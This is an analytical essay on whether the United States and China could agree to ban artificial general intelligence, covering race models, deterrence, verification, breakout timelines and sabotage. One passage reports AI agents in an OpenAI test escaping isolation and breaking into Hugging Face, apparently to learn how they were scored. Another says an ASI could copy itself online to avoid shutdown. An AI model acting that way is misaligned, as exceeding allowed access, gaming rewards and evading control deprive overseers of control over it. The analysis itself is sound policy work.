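An early model by researchers at Oxford makes racing look very dangerous but gives nobody a reason to stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is

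1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

If both teams know each other's capability, the chance of disaster at full enmity rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team cuts safety precautions when its rival is close behind. This complicates a ban, since inspections could show each state how close the other was, and that knowledge would do harm if the agreement later collapsed into a race. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

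Their teams cannot choose to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than total defeat. Katzke and Futerman question the second assumption because the danger grows with the advantage that ASI would bring. People who want to race for ASI usually expect it to overpower any army. If they are right, an uncontrolled ASI could overpower its maker's army too. A decisive lead would also probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls.

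They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and otherwise races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. These results depend heavily on the invented payoffs, however. They also describe a United States that expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese ASI as bad as extinction, it will race.

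Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In this model, two countries compete to build AGI first, and both suffer the same harm if either cuts corners. If a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, mutual caution is stable only if the harm exceeds 3. But a race in which both cut corners is stable however large the harm is, because one country's caution doesn't reduce the harm if the other still cuts corners.

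Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. By this reasoning, an agreement would become harder to keep as AGI came closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up during the race and finds that these risks could make cooperation possible.

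### A worked example

A simplified example with invented payoffs shows how the danger of losing control changes a state's choice. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a mutual pause 0.5 to each. If either state loses control, the result is a catastrophe worth −C to both. Each racer has a 15% chance of losing control, and a state that races alone always wins if it keeps control. If both race, the chance that they avoid catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and each then has an even chance of winning.

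If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.5, so racing is better when C is below about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C and pausing is worth −0.15C, so racing is better when C is below about 2.8.

| What happens | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 2.5 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
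| You pause, rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
| Kind of situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is always better |

In the trust dilemma, neither state would want to cheat if it trusted the other to pause, but each may need a high level of trust before pausing itself. If C is 2.5, a state should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. Verification could provide that confidence.

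C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, relative to how much worse defeat is than victory. If C is 2.5, the first gap is two and a half times as large as the second. A government that thought defeat almost as bad as extinction would have a C near zero and would race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

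The assumed chance of losing control matters just as much. At 5%, racing alone is worthwhile until C reaches 9, but at 30%, only until C reaches about 0.7. Ash says the danger would have to be well above 50% to deter anyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that this is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance is enough to deter a state.

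The claim that a state can be better off pausing whatever its rival does is less secure, because it assumes that a second racer adds a second chance of catastrophe. If the first ASI could stop any later one, only the winner's mistakes would matter. Joining a race would then add no danger, so a state that expected its rival to race would always do better to race too.

### Leaders and laggards

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the preprint behind *The Selfish Moratorium*, model a leader and a laggard. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the mathematics is simple enough to check. The quantities are

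- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability;
- W, the winner's advantage, where the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W;
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, compared with a safe win worth 1;
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, which makes the leader's victory less certain;
- s, the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses improves the racer's chances by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

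C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))Q − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)Q − 1

where Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The formulas give these thresholds:

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
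| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader, with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four situations. In "preemption", both states race. In "trust", both will pause if each expects the other to. In "safe harmony", both pause because racing is too dangerous. In "subversion", the leader pauses but the laggard keeps going, because it has less to lose and could overtake the leader. With the unequal rivals in the table, subversion occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. So a danger great enough to stop the leader might not stop the laggard.

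In this model, however, two states that pause still go on to build ASI, more slowly and without risk, and one of them wins. The leader in the table pauses so readily because it would then have an 88% chance of winning safely. An agreement that stopped both states permanently would remove that advantage, so the leader might be the more reluctant of the two to accept it. The model is therefore better evidence for a delay to make ASI safe than for an agreement never to build it.

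The 15% risk from racing is also less well supported than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on that scale. These are estimates of the overall risk from AI, whereas the figure in the model should be only the risk that racing adds. If careful development carried a 10% risk, racing might add only five percentage points. With a risk of 5% in the formulas instead of 15%, equal rivals would pause together only if C were above 2.9, rather than 1.6.

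### When the same danger encourages racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race partly because of the danger. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought a large lead would let the country slow down near the end and use the time gained for safety. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports his argument, because in it a leader well ahead of its rival pauses even if the rival doesn't. But the United States would have to race to gain that lead, which would leave less time for safety along the way. Its government would also have to be willing to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

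It may be more useful to give the laggard less to fear from losing the race. In the table's unequal race, halving W to 0.5 would lower the laggard's threshold for joining a pause from 3.6 to 1.3. The leader could lower W by promising to share the benefits of ASI, if the laggard believed the promise. Whether the first state to build ASI would gain so much is disputed.

States could also help each other avoid accidents, since none of them wants a rival to lose control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would be good in itself, but it would weaken the selfish case for a ban. In the worked example, cutting the chance of losing control from 15% to 5% would raise the value of C needed to deter a lone racer from 2.3 to 9.

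### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

All these results depend on how great leaders believe the danger is. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Several governments then set up institutes to test AI models.

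Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since moved the other way. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. Weeks later his administration set out to dismiss many of the federal employees who worked on AI, according to Rendall and colleagues.

The American public is more worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In an earlier Yahoo News and YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity one day. These worries may not affect how people vote.

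In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. This gave officials a real example of agents acting outside their limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards.

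The break-in shows that a leading company could not keep its agents inside a test. It is weaker evidence that AI could threaten a state, because the agents weren't trying to seize power. The victim was also an outside company, while the argument that states would refrain out of self-interest depends on AI harming whoever builds it. A government could reasonably conclude that laboratories need better security without wanting to stop AGI development.

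American officials have behaved roughly that way. In September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. The break-in may well have helped put runaway agents and AI incidents on the agenda of that month's talks with China, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The break-in has not led either government to propose a limit on what it may build.

Chinese leaders' views are harder to judge. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control and, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in another speech. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to ASI. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for ASI almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. American technology companies have a commercial interest in this story and have used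 it in lobbying. If China isn't racing, restraint would be easier to agree on than most Americans assume. But a country that is behind may also warn about AI because the country ahead would lose more from a halt, so China's statements alone don't show how much danger its leaders see.

### Leaders' interests and citizens' interests

The models treat each country as a single person who wants the country to survive and prosper. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that an American president who faces an election every four years may prefer short-term gains. Company founders and investors could also become very rich before anything went wrong, while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe.

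Katzke and Futerman warn that even a controlled superintelligence could let the few people in charge of it overrule elections, courts and the army, and they count this as a reason for the United States not to race. It is a good reason for citizens, but it may not deter the people who decide whether to race, because they may expect to be in charge of it.

A leader's age may matter too. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that ASI might cure ageing, so leaders could see it as their only way to avoid dying of old age. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. The post's author replied that most government leaders do not think about life extension when making decisions about AI, although company heads might. That seems right for now, but a leader who came to believe that ASI could kill everyone would probably also believe that it could cure ageing.

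Leaders' self-interest can favour restraint, because an uncontrolled AI would end their rule. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has spent decades making sure that nothing in China can challenge it. Such a government might fear a system it could not control even if it cared little about its citizens.

### Germ weapons and nuclear winter

States' fear of harming themselves has affected their weapons policy before. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A contagious disease could have spread back to the country that released it.

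Nixon also had other reasons to give up germ weapons. His advisers doubted that they were of much military use, since they acted slowly and depended on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It therefore lost little by giving up germ weapons. The same biological danger did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its programme. States might lose far more by giving up AGI, so their leaders would have to take the danger much more seriously than Nixon had to.

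The debate about nuclear winter concerned a weapon that states valued highly. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause severe cold across much of the world. If so, a country that launched a large nuclear attack might ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back. In 1986 the scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations that suggested much milder cooling. Researchers still disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

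Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the effect was possible but uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile defence. The superpowers began to reduce their arsenals a few years later, but they already had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war, and neither gave up its weapons. They could avoid a nuclear winter by not using them. A government convinced that AGI was uncontrollable could not build it and stay safe by leaving it unused, because building it would itself be dangerous. But it would have to be convinced by forecasts that nobody could safely test, and its officials could always find an expert who thought the danger was smaller.

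## Could a violation be stopped before it paid off?

If the United States or Russia had secretly deployed 50 more warheads than the 1,550 New START allowed, it would have gained almost nothing, because the other could still have destroyed its cities. American officials set a standard for verification that left room for such small violations. In 1988 the arms control adviser Paul Nitze called verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

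A single violation matters more under a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, because a state's first bomb matters far more than its 1,551st. But North Korea's bombs protect its government without letting it dominate other countries. If the first AGI gave its owner lasting dominance, one successful violation would be enough to secure that dominance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an advantage that large makes a ban impossible unless the other side can quickly detect a violation and respond. Whether a ban is feasible therefore depends partly on how large an advantage the first AGI would give its owner and how soon.

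### The intelligence explosion

The argument that a state could suddenly gain an enormous advantage depends on AI being able to improve AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that such a process might compress a decade of AI progress into a year. A state that began the process six months ahead could end the year more than nine years ahead of a rival that kept to the old pace.

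Good's conclusion does not follow automatically. Ideas may become harder to find, or research may run short of something that clever software cannot supply, such as chips for experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1

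where

- r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort;
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale;
- c is the number of points that a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient.

They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and they take c to be about 6.5. With these values, each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

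They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. By this estimate, AI is speeding up research but not by enough to sustain the acceleration.

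This result could easily change in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the trend behind the average is rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the gain were tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%.

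The condition matters to a ban because it describes a project that cannot get more chips or staff, and a secret project would be in roughly that position. Such a project would gradually slow down below the threshold but speed up above it, and denying it new chips would then no longer be enough. A shortage of compute for experiments would also constrain a secret project more than a large company. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

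### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over other states before it could dominate them. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would succeed, at least against a state with nuclear weapons. He makes his case in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

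Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why the United States, despite its wealth, cannot safely invade North Korea. To escape that danger, the owner of an AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could respond to a better missile shield with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or smuggle in small bombs along the routes that drug traffickers use. It could also disconnect its launch systems from outside networks to protect them from hacking.

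If Fearon is right, a government that secretly built AGI would gain much less than supporters of a race believe. It might become richer and better armed, but it could not conquer the United States or China. A ban would be easier to keep because the other parties could survive a missed violation. They would also have one less reason to want a ban, though the danger of losing control of AGI, on which Fearon takes no position, would remain.

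Fearon's argument applies only to states with a secure nuclear force or a dependable nuclear ally. He accepts that AGI could help an army seize territory from other states, and that it might weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted. A country could also lose its export industries and military secrets without losing any territory. Rendall and colleagues add that people wondering whether ASI could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it isn't evidence that ASI could do it. Fearon's argument seems strong for the first months or years after a violation, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, tests and trained crews. It is weaker if an ASI has had a decade to work.

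Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible.

### Would a lead last?

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy the technology. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, stealing what they learned and putting it to better use. Rendall and colleagues cite other researchers who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. This is plausible in today's open competition, because Chinese companies already have the staff and data centres to use what they learn.

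Under a ban, a secret project would employ fewer people and guard them more closely, so rivals would find it harder to steal its work. Those rivals would also have stopped frontier training and lost some researchers to other work, but they would still own nearly all the world's chips. A cheat with 10,000 hidden H100s would have about 0.05% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. If the other parties discovered the project early, they could restart their own research with far more compute and probably overtake it. That should discourage cheating, but it relies on the threat of restarting the race that the agreement was meant to end.

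### A timeline for a violation

A state that wanted AGI would have to obtain chips, put them in a building, train the model and use it to gain an advantage. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. Suppose that training AGI takes 10^26 FLOP, an illustrative figure, and that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

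| How the state cheats | Time to build | Time to train | What others might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a new site for 100,000 H100s | 4 to 12 months | 1 month | Construction and missing chips |
| Takes over a monitored site with 100,000 H100s | None | 1 month | Inspectors lose access at once |
| Uses 10,000 H100s already in hiding | None | 9 to 10 months | Possibly nothing |
| Uses 1,000 H100s already in hiding | None | 8 years | Possibly nothing |

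Suppose the other parties need two months to detect a violation, one to confirm it, and three to agree on a response and carry it out. They would stop a new site in time unless the state built it at close to record speed. A takeover wouldn't require the two months of detection, but the model would still be finished three months before they acted. With a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, they would have several months to spare if they noticed it at all. But if the compute required to train the model fell threefold a year, in two years the same cluster could train it in about a month.

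The length of the last stage, turning the model into an advantage, is the hardest to estimate. Hendrycks has said that a fleet of AIs doing fully automated research would probably need months to reach superintelligence. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI. A violator that takes over a monitored site might therefore need four months to benefit, or it might need more than three years. Sanctions and diplomacy might work within three years, but if the violator needed only four months, the other parties would have to agree on a response almost as soon as the inspectors lost access.

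Governments can respond to a threat within days. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and the naval blockade began ten days later. But governments usually take longer, as they did with Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant became public knowledge in August 2002, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The photographs from Cuba showed missiles that could reach American cities, whereas Iran could say that Natanz would make fuel for power stations. Evidence of a forbidden training run would be much more like the evidence from Natanz, because the developer could also claim a permitted purpose.

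### How breakout worked in Iran

A nuclear programme's breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the nuclear deal of 2015, American officials estimated that Iran needed two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond. The deal achieved this by cutting Iran's installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt both. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days, although Iran would have needed many more months to make a usable warhead.

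Negotiators of an AGI agreement could also decide how much time they would need to stop a violation and limit equipment accordingly. They might cap the number of chips at each site so that anyone who seized one would need at least a year to produce a dangerous model there. But they don't know how much compute such a model would need, whereas nuclear negotiators knew fairly precisely how much uranium a bomb required and how fast each type of centrifuge could enrich it.

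Short breakout times also give rivals a reason to strike early. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran was only days or weeks from having enough uranium for a bomb, but American intelligence agencies judged that it had not decided to build one. Because Iran could have produced the uranium so soon after deciding to, the attackers acted on its capability and did not wait for a decision. States that feared a takeover of monitored data centres would have a similar motive to attack before any violation.

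### Why a finished model cannot be taken back

States have undone nuclear programmes. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and let the IAEA examine the material and the records. Libya gave up its centrifuge programme, and in 2004 American aircraft carried parts of it to Tennessee. In both cases officials had physical objects to count, seal or remove.

A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a pocket book. An ordinary ten-gigabit connection could copy it in less than half an hour. If a government trained such a model and then gave in to pressure, it could let inspectors wipe every machine in the data centre while keeping a copy in a safe. An air strike on the data centre would also leave that copy intact, even though it would destroy the chips.

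Chips would still limit what the owner could do with the model. Its weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s, so a cluster of 1,000 could hold at most 40 copies, although each copy can work on many tasks at once. Taking away chips after training would therefore reduce the danger, but the other parties would have to keep the owner short of chips indefinitely. The model could also be stolen or sold, and a second country could then use it without repeating the training. An AI outside its makers' control might also spread itself. Rendall and colleagues think an ASI could easily send copies through the internet, as computer viruses do, so its makers could no longer switch it off. Responding after the first training run may therefore be too late to stop AGI, even if the same response would stop a nuclear programme after its first bomb.

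### Cutting off chips, sanctions and force

In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes a graded set of penalties, each with a clearly stated trigger. Other states would begin by refusing to sell chips or rent out computing power. This would work well against a state that still needed chips for a new data centre, but would do little in the short term against one that already had them.

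Brundage also suggests chips that other countries could switch off remotely. Finke describes proposals in which the parties collectively hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that withholding a key would halt development. This would be the fastest response and one of the least violent. It would also let a rival shut down a country's data centres during an unrelated crisis, including those serving its banks or armed forces. Finke assumes no such system exists and concludes that states would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

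Sanctions could include tariffs, limits on financial transactions, refused visas and a full trade embargo. They might deter a government that had not yet broken the agreement, but they would probably be too slow to interrupt a training run that takes a month. The first UN sanctions on Iran came four years after its enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed.

The remaining option is force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligence would be suicidal, defend force as a last resort in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book. They cite the American strike on Iran as a precedent. The strike is a reasonable precedent for action against a country without nuclear weapons, which the United States and China could both credibly threaten, but a poor one for action by either of them against the other. Its results were also incomplete, since inspectors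 could not verify in the following months what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium.

A large data centre is easy to hit, but its owner may retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might do so if it became evident that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, much as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba. Brundage distinguishes a strike made out of general fear from a penalty for breaking a defined standard. An agreement would help by setting such a standard, so that a government would know in advance what would provoke an attack and could avoid it.

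### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from starting an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, even without a treaty. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made such a bid, its rivals would disable the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres.

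*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may happen by default. It lists as precedents the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and US cyberattacks against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But it says the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could disrupt it. Critics of MAIM doubt that either condition would be met.

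Violations would be hard to detect because no single event marks the arrival of AGI in the way that a nuclear test shakes seismographs around the world. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI researcher David Abecassis objects that companies would approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. By the time a rival was sure, it might have almost no time left to act. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

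Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy after an attack on the software. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them. He acknowledges that this is a small and informal sample, but it fits the history of Iran's programme, which grew after Stuxnet. If sabotage cannot guarantee failure, the threat has to include wider attacks, which are more likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may improve cyber defences until missiles are the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

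AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the attempt to build ASI creates the incentive for conflict, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This seems right, but although it shows that states would want to sabotage each other, it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would restrain them. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, both of which rivals can monitor. The draft treaty that his colleagues at MIRI published later that year sets almost the same limits. Deterrence could therefore help to enforce an agreement, but it needs most of the same monitoring, and states would still have to negotiate.

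### Leaving with notice

A state that wants to build AGI may not need to cheat if the agreement lets it leave, as most arms treaties do. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed withdrawal after six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests, and the United States withdrew under this clause in 2002. New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention all require three months' notice, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but suspended it a day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

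Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice before a member withdraws. He reasons that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest such data centre took around four months to build. In a study of 86 international agreements, four months ranked at the 28th percentile of notice periods, so it would be fairly short but not unusual. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. International law would then normally hold members to the agreement unless all of them consented to end it or circumstances changed fundamentally.

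He bases the notice period on what a departing member needs, but the remaining members also need time to respond, and four months may be too little. A departing member would already have its chips installed, so with 100,000 H100s it could complete the imagined run of 10^26 FLOP one month after its notice expired. The others would therefore have five months to change its mind, stop it or prepare to race. This is still better than a secret violation, because the warning is certain and monitoring could continue until the notice expired. A year's notice would be safer for the remaining members, but a government afraid of being trapped in the agreement while an outsider caught up would be less willing to sign.

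## Does it help that AGI has not been built and that few could build it?

Only a few researchers think AGI already exists, so most governments would not see a ban as giving up something they had. A ban would in this way resemble treaties that kept weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them. It would also need very few governments to agree at first, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Both facts should help, but AI companies already earn a great deal from the work that a ban would stop.

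### Weapons banned before anyone relied on them

In 1969 President Nixon said that keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to the Federation of American Scientists' online history, *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, explain that early bans can be easier because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon and no officials have an interest in defending it. But governments also don't know how useful the weapon will be or how much harm it will do. People understood the full horror of poison gas and nuclear bombs only after states had used them.

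| Ban | Earlier use | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from balloons, 1899 | Very little | Low, but rising fast | Expired, then failed |
| Weapons and bases in Antarctica, 1959 | None | Low | Held |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None | Low compared with missiles | No known violation |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | None | Low compared with submarines | Held |
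| Changing the environment as a weapon, 1977 | Rainmaking | Uncertain | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost none | Moderate | Held |

All six bans came early, but the one on bombing from the air still failed. States adopted it for five years, at a time when balloons could not bomb accurately. By 1907 aircraft had improved, and France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911.

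Low military value seems to explain the successes better. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and a submarine is harder to find than a launcher fixed to the seabed. Even so, the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, which the treaty banning orbital weapons arguably allowed.

During the seabed talks, the Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses of the ocean floor. The United States refused because it relied on underwater equipment to track submarines. The final treaty banned only weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor, which the superpowers hardly wanted, and allowed the military uses they valued. But the tracking equipment was already in place, so we can't tell from this case whether its usefulness mattered more than the fact that it already existed.

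The ban on environmental weapons was only partly preventive. The US Air Force had secretly seeded clouds from 1967 to 1972 to slow traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, according to the Union of International Associations. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated in private and presented identical drafts of a treaty in August 1975, according to FAS. The treaty bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" (ICRC, *The ENMOD Convention*, 2026), so it may permit smaller rainmaking efforts. Scharre and Lamberth believe that environmental weapons and blinding lasers would both have had military value, and that the bans held partly because they were so narrow.

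Blinding lasers are the most useful comparison. Sweden and Switzerland began campaigning against them in 1986, but many governments thought the weapons were science fiction until companies advertised two of them for sale in early 1995. Later that year the United States reversed a 22-year-old policy and joined 43 other countries in approving a ban (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The ban still allowed armies to use lasers to aim weapons or to dazzle soldiers temporarily.

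The campaign group Human Rights Watch later cited this success when it urged the same countries to ban fully autonomous weapons. It wanted negotiations to begin at the end of 2016 and finish within one or two years, but governments did not meet that timetable. Both campaigns began before the weapons were in wide use, and both sought a ban under the same treaty. The results probably differed partly because major powers expected autonomous weapons to be much more useful, though these weapons are also harder to define.

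By this standard, AGI looks more like aircraft in 1907 than like Antarctica. *The Tragedy of Productivity* observes that chemical and biological weapons had limited strategic value, and that nuclear weapons have great value but only for military purposes. States expect AI to bring both military and economic power. An early ban on AGI would therefore require governments to give up a technology they expect to be extremely valuable, which the successful bans did not require. Fear of losing control could persuade them to do so, but strong enough evidence of that danger might arrive only when AGI was very close.

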